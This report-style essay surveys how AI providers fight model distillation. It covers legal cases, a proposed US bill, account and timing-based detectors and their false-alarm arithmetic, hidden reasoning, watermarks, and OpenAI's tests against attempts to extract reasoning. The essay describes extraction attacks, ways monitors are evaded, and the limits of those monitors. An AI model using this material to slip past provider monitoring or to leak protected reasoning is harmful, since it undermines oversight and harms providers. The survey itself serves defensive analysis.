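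American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and other people can't readily discover it by proper means. Proper means include reverse engineering but not misrepresentation. Troutman (2025) asks whether details that a model freely gives out can still be a trade secret. Pathway argued that they could not and, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*, described prompting a public interface as lawful reverse engineering. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports that Pathway also accused OpenEvidence of opening Pathway accounts under false pretences to compare the two products.

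The court never had to decide the question, because OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case in October 2025 after Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence planned to pursue the same allegations in another suit. OpenEvidence settled a third case, against Veracity Health, soon afterwards.

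OpenEvidence accused Doximity's executives and employees of posing as doctors by using identification numbers issued to American medical providers. These numbers are in a searchable government register, so entering someone else's is closer to giving a false name than to stealing a password. The Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) reports in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解* that OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret claim but kept those for computer fraud, breach of contract and unjust enrichment. In January 2026, Judge Richard Stearns allowed both companies' claims against each other to proceed, a ruling that decides only whether the allegations would support a claim if true. The companies settled in October 2026, while still exchanging evidence.

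Compulife ran a website that gave the public free life insurance quotes, and a hacker working for a competitor wrote a program that collected more than 43 million of them. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama held that the database behind the quotes could be a trade secret even though each quote was public, so taking enough quotes could amount to taking the secret. The same court upheld a finding of misappropriation in 2024.

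The Compulife case may be the most useful precedent for a company whose model someone has distilled. Like Compulife, such a company sells individual answers while trying to protect what produces them. But Compulife's competitor had copied a large part of the database, while a model trained on Claude's answers contains none of Claude's weights. Anthropic would have to identify the secret that the other company had acquired. Hidden reasoning would be a better candidate than ordinary answers, because the provider tries to withhold it.

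Other countries' rules may also allow some forms of copying. The EU's 2016 directive on trade secrets generally allows people to learn a secret by observing, studying or testing a product that is available to the public. In China, Beijing's intellectual property court ruled in 2025 that a company had competed unfairly by using the structure and parameters of a model behind one of Douyin's cartoon filters. That decision protects a model against direct copying, but it is unclear whether it would also cover training another model on the original's outputs.

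### Copyright and technical protections

Copyright is an even weaker basis for a claim over a model's answers. American copyright requires a human author, as a federal appeals court confirmed in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), and a model's answer may not have one. Even if it did, OpenAI and Anthropic assign whatever rights they have in the output to the customer. Since 1988, British law has given copyright in some computer-generated works to the person who arranged for their creation, but this would help little if a provider has assigned its rights to the customer.

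The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 also forbids breaking technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. Courts are still deciding what counts as one. In December 2025, Stein (2025), in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*, dismissed a DMCA claim by the publisher Ziff Davis. Ziff Davis alleged that OpenAI had ignored its robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, says this was the first such ruling in AI copyright litigation. Like robots.txt, a clause against distillation is only a request, and a program can ignore it without breaking any technical measure.

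Reddit had more success alleging that SerpApi had bypassed a real barrier, Google's SearchGuard system for blocking automated searches, to collect Reddit posts from Google's results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court let most of the DMCA claims proceed. It dismissed the state-law claims of unfair competition and unjust enrichment because federal copyright law overrides them.

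Hidden reasoning is protected by something more like SearchGuard than robots.txt. OpenAI could therefore argue that the users who made its models reveal this reasoning in July 2026 bypassed a technical measure. But the DMCA covers only measures that protect copyrighted works, so OpenAI would face the same authorship problem.

### Security researchers and auditors

These rules can also restrict people who are trying to make models safer. Estimating a model's hidden size is a security test, but it could also count as an attempt to discover the model's underlying components. Testing for jailbreaks requires sending requests that the usage rules forbid. An auditor may need several accounts, or an account under another name, to find out how the provider treats ordinary customers.

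The academics in *Sandvig* wanted to create fake accounts on job websites to test for discrimination, and sued because they feared prosecution. In 2020, the judge ruled that breaking a consumer website's terms would not by itself be a crime under the CFAA's access provision. In 2022, the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under that law. Neither the ruling nor the policy prevents a company from suing a researcher for breach of contract or closing their account. The policy deals with security flaws, so it is less clear how far it covers tests for other problems, such as political bias.

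*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two voluntary commitments for providers. The first is a legal safe harbour, a promise not to sue people who do good-faith research and follow established rules for reporting flaws. The second is a technical safe harbour, which would protect those researchers from losing their accounts. Independent reviewers, such as universities, could approve researchers in advance, or providers could offer a fair appeal to anyone they suspend. Hundreds of people signed an open letter in support.

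A promise not to suspend accounts that send suspicious requests would be very useful to attackers, who would pretend to be researchers. Advance approval reduces this risk, but it takes time and favours people with university backing. Appeals are open to more people, but they help only after the research has stopped. The legal promise is safer for providers, since they can still sue anyone who causes harm or breaks the rules. Its value to researchers depends on who decides what counts as good faith. When Longpre and colleagues wrote, some companies reserved that decision entirely for themselves.

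In 2024, researchers asked for a DMCA exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour. The US Copyright Office recommended against it, mainly because the researchers' difficulties came from providers' terms and account suspensions, which an exemption wouldn't change. This supports the case for voluntary commitments, because providers could still use other laws if one were changed.

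Providers have opened some kinds of testing to outsiders. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to take legal action against people who report ordinary security flaws under their disclosure policies. They have mostly handled jailbreaks through separate programmes for testers they select. In 2025, both offered up to $25,000 for a single jailbreak that worked across a whole set of dangerous questions. OpenAI's testers had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. These programmes help the companies find faults but are a poor substitute for independent audits, because the company chooses the testers and can restrict what they publish.

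### American measures against distillation

The White House memorandum of April 2026 treated foreign distillation as a national security threat. It also described the CFAA and the federal trade-secrets law as inadequate for dealing with it at scale, according to 何 (2026) in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*.

The government can already use export controls without winning a court case. Companies need a licence to supply certain American goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. To add a company to the list, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests. Just Security recommends listing DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax first, then imposing financial sanctions if they don't stop.

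Adding a company to the list can make it harder for that company to buy chips, but it doesn't prevent anyone from opening an account under a false name. The Commerce Department listed Zhipu, now called Z.AI, in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, and the September 2026 advisory still named it among the companies accused of distillation. Just Security also notes that other listed Chinese companies have set up new subsidiaries within weeks to get around the restrictions.

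Congress has considered a law specifically about distillation. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8283, dates from 15 April, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to none. The bill would require federal agencies to identify foreign organisations that illicitly extract technical features of American models to build or improve their own. Those organisations would face export controls and sanctions. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which endorses the bill, says the government would publish a list of them. The Commerce Department would also have to share threat information with American developers.

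The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the reports and information sharing would cost $35 million through 2031 and require the equivalent of five full-time employees. The office expects the sanctions to affect only a small number of people and organisations.

Critics of the bill, according to 何, object that it relies too heavily on breaches of terms of service. These private contracts differ between companies and can change at any time, so a provider could in effect rewrite the conditions for a federal sanction. The critics would limit the bill to deliberate account fraud combined with systematic extraction. They also want a public summary of the evidence against each listed company, and explicit protection for safety research and open-source development. With the proposed limit, the bill would not cover an honest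 customer who merely broke a rule about competing models, which would be consistent with *Van Buren*.

The full House had still not voted on the bill, according to The Lobby's tracking page, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to pass it. The bill will expire unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

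In October, a Republican and a Democrat in the House proposed a more modest bill, the AI Cyber Defense Act. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards for preventing distillation by organisations from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. It contains no new penalties for copying. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, points out that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing among open-model developers.

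## 2025 to 2026: Telling hostile use from ordinary use

Providers must decide every day which customers to serve, so they can't wait for a standards institute to define a distillation attack. Most of the requests they judge look normal.

In an example Anthropic bases on prompts it has received, the user tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and to support its findings with "complete and transparent reasoning". Thousands of honest businesses could have written that prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times through hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

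Even repetition can be innocent. A popular data-analysis product could use this exact text as its system prompt and send it a million times a month. But its requests would normally come from one account, or from a few accounts with the same owner, and each request would contain a different customer's data.

A request also doesn't show whether the sender has the provider's permission to train on the answer.

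The table compares what a provider would typically see of four kinds of user:

| User | Requests | Account and payment | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer testing a product | Nearly identical prompts with small changes | One company, usually paying in its own name | Bursts before a release |
| Auditor | Standard test questions, often on one subject | One or a few accounts, sometimes under another name | A short, intense burst |
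| Relay customer | Ordinary questions, mixed with strangers' | The relay's account, perhaps under a false name | Steady use at all hours |
| Distiller | Many tasks in a few valuable fields, often asking for full reasoning | Many accounts, perhaps with shared payment details | Heavy use from the first day |

The developer is the easiest to clear, because the provider can ask about the product. The auditor looks most like the distiller, since both send large sets of difficult questions and save the answers. The provider can't see that the auditor then scores the answers while the distiller trains on them, because both do this on their own computers. A relay customer's harmless question may arrive through the same account as a distiller's.

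### Detectors for single accounts

Early detectors looked for odd behaviour within one account. Mika Juuti and colleagues published PRADA in 2019 to protect classifiers like those in the 2016 experiments. Many extraction attacks made new inputs by altering earlier ones, as Papernot and colleagues had done with handwritten digits. PRADA measures the distance between each new input and the most similar earlier one that received the same label. For natural pictures, these distances tend to follow a bell curve. PRADA flags an account when its distances depart too far from that curve.

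Around the same time, Steven Chen, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner developed stateful detection to catch people searching for adversarial examples, as Microsoft's red team did with its altered picture. The detector stores each account's earlier queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too similar to several of them. Ordinary users, such as people uploading holiday photographs, rarely send hundreds of nearly identical images.

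Both methods work best if one attacker uses one account. Researchers knew this assumption was weak, and it failed in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026. Those campaigns ran 16 million exchanges through 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A programmer with a coding agent could reach that number in a few days.

PRADA also works less well on text. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) adapted it to language model queries. The adapted version flagged 7.3% of honest traffic and caught 77.8% of the traffic that came entirely from attackers. When only 5% of the queries came from attackers, it caught 18.9%.

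### Detectors for groups of accounts

Liu and colleagues' own detector examines queries in batches of 1,500, regardless of which accounts sent them. It first converts each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the new batch with batches of past honest queries, using the same kind of calculation that Gao and colleagues used to check which model an API serves. The resulting score rises when queries in the new batch resemble one another more than they resemble the old ones. The provider sets the alarm threshold by comparing honest batches with each other, so it needs no examples of attacks.

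This detector flagged 0.3% of honest batches and every batch that came entirely from attackers. It caught 93.7% of batches in which attackers had sent 10% of the queries, and 59.0% of those in which they had sent 5%, or 75 of 1,500 queries.

The false-alarm rate would probably be higher in real use, because in each test the honest queries used to set the threshold came from the same collection as those used to check it. Real customers ask about different subjects when exams approach or a new product comes out. Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tested the method on real chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, with thresholds based on earlier weeks, and it raised a false alarm in 11.6% of weeks.

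Khilar also built a monitor that detects accounts whose topics shift away from the previous month's traffic in the same direction. To test it, Khilar added artificial campaigns to the conversations. Each campaign used 50 accounts that sent about 1,640 queries a week in total, or 33 per account, which was typical of the honest users. Campaigns that took their questions from a public mathematics dataset triggered the monitor in 86% to 100% of weeks, depending on the version, with false alarms in about 2% of weeks. Khilar measured these rates on 17 weeks of data set aside until the design was finished. On the earlier data, monitors that checked each account separately caught almost nothing.

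One version of the monitor flagged only 12% to 31% of the campaign's accounts, or about 6 to 15 out of 50, but 94% to 100% of the accounts it flagged belonged to the campaign. An investigator could use these accounts as a starting point for finding the rest.

The same version also raised false alarms when Khilar simulated a group running a standard mathematics test from three or ten accounts. It did so in about 80% of weeks, as often as it raised alarms for distillation. The monitor detects a coordinated change of subject, which companies also produce when they compare models before buying one.

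Khilar proves a limit on what any monitor of this kind can do. Suppose an honest group that asks the same sorts of questions as a campaign is active in a share $\pi$ of weeks, and the provider accepts false alarms in a share $\alpha$ of weeks. The chance of detecting the campaign in a given week is then at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\pi}$$

If such a group appears in 10% of weeks and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, the monitor can catch the campaign in at most 10% of the weeks it is active. Better software can't raise this limit unless it uses information other than the questions. Relays are particularly difficult because many of their questions come from real people.

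The success rates also depend on the share of accounts that belong to campaigns. The artificial campaigns made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in each test, but 50 such accounts would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000. When the share was 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. A large provider therefore can't expect to catch 86% of campaigns this way.

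Monitoring may still reduce how much someone gains by copying a model. In one experiment, campaigns that no detector caught improved a student model at most 42% as much as an easily detected campaign did. The experiment used only one very small model and one mathematics test.

### Payments, volume and timing

Providers have evidence besides the questions users ask. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise them to watch for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, individual accounts with the traffic of a large company, and customers whose use is very high for the price of their subscription. Anthropic looks for shared payment methods and for accounts that become active in a coordinated way.

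Each of these signs also fits some honest customers. A company that has just moved from another provider may reach its limits on the first day, and colleagues often share a company card. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that large business workloads can look similar, so high volume alone doesn't prove malice.

Timing can reveal that one program controls many accounts. For example, a program might have eight workers that share 40 API keys. Each worker sends a request, waits for the answer, then sends another with a different key. At most eight requests are in progress at once, and the total stays close to eight. If 40 unrelated people were each busy a fifth of the time, the average would also be eight, but the total would often be as low as five or as high as eleven.

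In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) measures this with the ratio

$$R = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X_1 + \dots + X_n)}{\operatorname{Var}(X_1) + \dots + \operatorname{Var}(X_n)}$$

where $X_i$ is the number of requests in progress on key $i$, and the variance, Var, measures how much a number fluctuates. Unrelated users give a ratio of about 1. The eight workers give a ratio close to 0, because whenever one key goes quiet another becomes busy.

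Khilar tested whether timing could find the rest of a group once an investigator had identified 20% of its accounts. Within 20 minutes, timing could rank a randomly chosen account from the rest of the group above an unrelated one 92% to 100% of the time, depending on how the program chose its keys. Some tests used real traffic from Chutes, a company that hosts AI models, with up to 3,069 accounts.

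At 92%, about 8% of unrelated accounts rank above a typical member of the group. Among 3,000 unrelated accounts, that is about 240, so investigators can use the ranking to decide where to look first, but it is far too weak to justify bans. In these tests, searching the real traffic without known accounts to start from failed.

A provider also can't tell from timing what the accounts are for. A legitimate company that spreads its work over several keys produces the same pattern, as Khilar's tests confirmed. To check a suspected link, a provider can randomly delay the end of some answers by a fraction of a second and see whether requests on another account then start late too. A matching delay is better evidence that one program controls both accounts, but it isn't evidence of distillation. Honest customers included in the test also wait slightly longer for their answers.

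### False alarms among a million accounts

Distillers are rare, so even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. If a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and 1,000 of them belong to distillers, a detector that catches 95% of the distillers' accounts finds 950. If it also flags 1% of the other 999,000 accounts, it produces 9,990 false alarms. Only 950 of the 10,940 flags, or 8.7%, are then correct.

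In general, if a share $h$ of accounts is hostile and the detector flags a share $t$ of hostile accounts and a share $f$ of honest ones, the proportion of flags that are right is

$$\frac{ht}{ht + (1-h)f}$$

Reducing the false alarms makes a very large difference:

| Honest accounts flagged | Distillers flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | 48.7% |
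| 0.01% | 950 | 100 | 90.5% |

Catching more distillers hardly raises the share of flags that are correct. Even if the first detector caught all 1,000, only 9.1% of its flags would be correct. If there were only 100 distillers, even the detector in the last row would be wrong in about half its flags.

A provider could reach the last row by combining two signals. Suppose one detector checks prompts and another checks payments, and each catches 95% of distillers and flags 1% of honest accounts. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.01% of honest accounts trigger both, and 90% of the accounts that do are distillers. But their mistakes probably are related, because an honest company testing models from several accounts may repeat its prompts and pay for all the accounts with one card. If a fifth of the honest accounts that trigger the first detector also trigger the second, 1,998 honest accounts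 trigger both, and only 31% of the accounts that do are distillers.

Whether 8.7% is good enough depends on what the provider does with the flagged accounts. They are almost 90 times as likely to be hostile as accounts picked at random, so they are worth investigating, but at ten minutes each this would take one person about 46 working weeks. Banning them all automatically would cut off more than ten honest customers for every distiller.

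Repeated checks wrongly flag more honest customers. If the provider ran even the best detector in the table once a week, and its errors fell on honest customers at random each week, it would wrongly flag about 5,200 of them at least once within a year.

Published error rates use different units, so a reader can't simply put them into this calculation. Liu and colleagues count batches of queries, while Khilar counts weeks in which the query monitor raised an alarm. Anthropic's classifier, which blocks attempts to extract reasoning, wrongly stops fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. A programmer whose coding agent sends 500 requests a day could lose up to one every two days if the mistakes were evenly spread.

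Measuring these rates on a real service is difficult because nobody knows every customer's intentions. In *Inference-Layer Security*, Lee (2026) simulated an AI company's users so that it was known which ones were attackers. Lee scored a detector on how well it found attackers without false alarms, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.993 against the truth but 0.313 against the records a real safety team would have. If a detector correctly flags 1,000 attackers and the team has confirmed only 300 of them, the other 700 look like false alarms. The high score probably overstates the detector's performance, because the detector learned from the same simulation, but the gap is a good reason to be careful with error rates that companies calculate from their own investigations.

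### Identity checks, usage limits and bans

Anthropic now checks applicants more carefully in its programmes for education, security research and start-ups, which people often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. The checks make extra work for groups that may have few documents to show, such as students and independent researchers, and they don't prevent attackers from using stolen keys.

OpenAI has tried to get more control over relays. Since 20 November 2026, it has required advance approval for businesses that connect other people directly to its models, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026). Companies that only build a model into their own product don't need approval. An approved relay could help OpenAI trace abuse to a particular customer, but small, honest resellers now have to wait for a review.

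Usage limits work against only some campaigns. Khilar cites two from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026. One made more than 151 million exchanges in three months through about 3,500 accounts, or nearly 500 per account per day. A limit of 100 a day would have cut that by about four fifths, but it would also have restricted every programmer whose coding agent needs more. The other was a relay that sent almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about six per account per day, which is below any limit that customers would accept.

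OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). If it banned 10,000 accounts in a week and 1% of those bans were wrong, 100 honest customers would lose their accounts. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, some less than two hours after they began an attack, 许 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*.

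Fast bans limit how many of a model's outputs a copier can collect. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many of the teacher's outputs the copier obtains. But fast bans also leave less time for a human to check the evidence, so a provider that bans within two hours needs a quick appeal process.

Anthropic tightens the usage limits of accounts that repeatedly try to extract reasoning. Since 24 September it has also charged for requests blocked by its most accurate safeguards, which have a false-alarm rate below 0.1%. Persistent attackers now pay for blocked requests, but so does the occasional honest customer whose request is blocked by mistake.

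Distillers pay for what they use, so providers lose money by stopping them. Anthropic says that it has given up "meaningful" revenue on trillions of tokens, and that companies find it easier to do nothing. It also worries that distillers will move to providers with weaker defences.

Anthropic and OpenAI share technical signs of attacks with other companies, and the agencies want cloud platforms and relays to take part as well. Sharing could reveal a campaign that looks small on each platform, but it could also spread mistakes. If one company wrongly flags a researcher and three others act on the warning, the researcher loses access to four services. Unless the companies record where each suspicion began, the four bans may then look like independent evidence against the researcher.

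### Restrictions on reasoning

Providers can make answers less useful for training instead of trying to identify the person asking. They already withhold most of their models' reasoning, and Anthropic and OpenAI have published experiments that suggest how much this helps.

Anthropic trained one student model on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning and another on summaries of it. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the second scored 71.8%. In the OpenAI experiment described earlier, the student trained on full reasoning scored 36.0% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting known software flaws, and the student trained on summaries scored 26.2%. On SEC-bench Pro, another security test, they scored 38.4% and 30.6%, respectively.

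Those OpenAI figures apply when the students could use up to about 520,000 tokens to reason. With a limit of about 16,000, the student trained on summaries scored 18.0% on ExploitBench, while the one trained on full reasoning scored 13.6%. Full reasoning therefore seems to help mainly with long, difficult work. Summaries were still good training material in both companies' experiments, so withholding the full reasoning slows copying but doesn't stop it.

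The newest restrictions also change how programs use the API. If a caller alters an earlier message, GPT-6.2 discards the reasoning that follows it. Customers who opened Anthropic API accounts after 31 August 2026 can't edit the conversation history at all with Claude Fable 5.1 or Claude Opus 5.5.

Many honest developers alter the conversation history to save money, for instance by replacing old messages with a summary or cutting a long tool result. GPT-6.2 may then have to redo its reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and sometimes produces a worse answer. OpenAI offers its own way of shortening conversations that keeps later reasoning intact, but developers have to rewrite their programs to use it.

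Customers also lose a way to check what their agents are doing. O’Shei, a developer, objects that the reasoning often contains the first sign that an agent has stopped following instructions. If an agent is about to delete the wrong database, a summary could leave out the step where it went wrong. O’Shei accepts that reasoning isn't always a reliable account of what a model is doing. A provider could reduce the harm by giving full reasoning to customers it has vetted, although this would favour large companies over individual developers.

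Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence suggesting that the company's new methods have cut the data distillers collect by about 90% to 99%. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that the figure refers to reasoning tokens. A fall that large is probably real, but Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects. The figure also doesn't cover ordinary answers, which distillers can still buy.

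### Altered answers and watermarks

The NSA, CISA and FBI also recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make the answers less useful as training data. The advantage over a ban, which a distiller notices immediately, is that a distiller who misses the changes may waste weeks training on bad data.

Honest customers may not notice a slightly wrong answer either, so they are less likely to complain than customers whose accounts are blocked. With the first detector in the table, more than ten honest accounts would get altered answers for every distiller's account that did. The people affected could include a programmer who copies a faulty fix into a product, or a nurse checking a dose.

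The distillers may be better prepared than honest users to detect the countermeasure. The agencies themselves say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking answer quality and detecting countermeasures. A company about to spend millions on training has good reason to test its data, while a person asking a single question usually has to trust the reply. The countermeasure could therefore do more harm to honest users hit by mistake than to its targets.

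It would also interfere with independent testing. An auditor who sends a standard set of questions looks like a distiller, so the provider might send the auditor altered answers. The auditor would then publish results for a model that ordinary customers don't use, and neither the auditor nor the readers would know.

The harm depends on what the provider changes. A shorter explanation is fairly safe if its conclusion stays correct, but a deliberate error in code or medical advice is not. If providers use this method at all, they should limit it to changes an honest customer would accept, and require much stronger evidence than a single automatic flag.

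A watermark is gentler because the answer can remain correct. At each position, the provider's software uses a secret key to divide the possible tokens into two halves and makes the model slightly favour one. A 1,000-token text would contain about 500 tokens from the favoured half without the watermark, and might contain 600 with it. A count of 600 is more than six standard deviations above 500, so it is almost impossible by chance. In a 20-token reply, the same proportion would be 12 tokens instead of 10, which could easily happen by chance.

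A student model trained on a lot of watermarked text can pick up a faint version of the same preference, which the provider may then detect in the student's answers. This gives the provider evidence after the copying but doesn't prevent it. The watermark also doesn't show how the developer got the text, because customers publish models' answers on the web, and a developer who collected web pages could end up with a watermarked model without opening an account. For honest users, the main drawback is a slight distortion in the choice of words, which matters more in code or exact quotations than in an essay.

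### OpenAI's tests in November 2026

On 20 November OpenAI published test results for its defences against people trying to extract hidden reasoning. It compared GPT-6 Astra, with the safeguards it had at its release in September, with GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out on 17 November:

| Reasoning the attack tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
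| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The figures are average success rates for six AI models playing the attacker. These models had only the information available to an outside user, and could change their approach after seeing how the target responded. This makes the test harder for the target than a fixed list of old attacks, which a model can learn to recognise one by one.

OpenAI trained GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse requests for its reasoning, partly by using attacks that had worked before. One classifier checks the input, and another checks the output, including instructions sent to external tools, for leaked reasoning. OpenAI also stopped older, less protected models from reading the reasoning of newer ones.

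The results don't show which of these changes mattered most, because OpenAI changed the model and the safeguards together. OpenAI has begun adding some of the new safeguards to GPT-6 Astra, and results for that combination would help separate the two effects. The size of the improvement also reflects a weak starting point, since more than half the attacks on earlier reasoning had succeeded in September.

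The lower success rate against GPT-6.2 Astra would hinder attackers who need thousands of examples. If each of the 16,000 requests from the two busiest days of the July campaign had been an attack that succeeded at the rates found in the test, GPT-6 Astra would have revealed its reasoning about 8,600 times and GPT-6.2 Astra 32 times. Thirty-two examples are almost useless for training. But an attacker who needs only one success would still have an 86% chance of at least one in 1,000 independent attempts, even at 0.2% per attempt.

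A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed one shows only that this attack didn't work. If 1,000 attacks chosen at random from a large collection all fail, the collection's success rate is probably below 0.3%. That estimate doesn't cover attacks that people have yet to invent, because nobody can sample those at random. The attacking models tried the approaches they generated, and a person might think of something different. OpenAI first noticed the July campaign on its live service, after its models had gone on sale.

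Tests of this kind are more useful for catching old faults that come back, since a new model can easily reopen a hole that its predecessor had closed. OpenAI advises other developers to record every successful attack and retry them all whenever they change their safeguards.

OpenAI didn't publish how often the new safeguards block honest requests, as 日本時事新聞 points out. A model that refused every question about its own work would score a perfect 0% in these tests, but it would be little help to a developer trying to learn why an agent had deleted a file.
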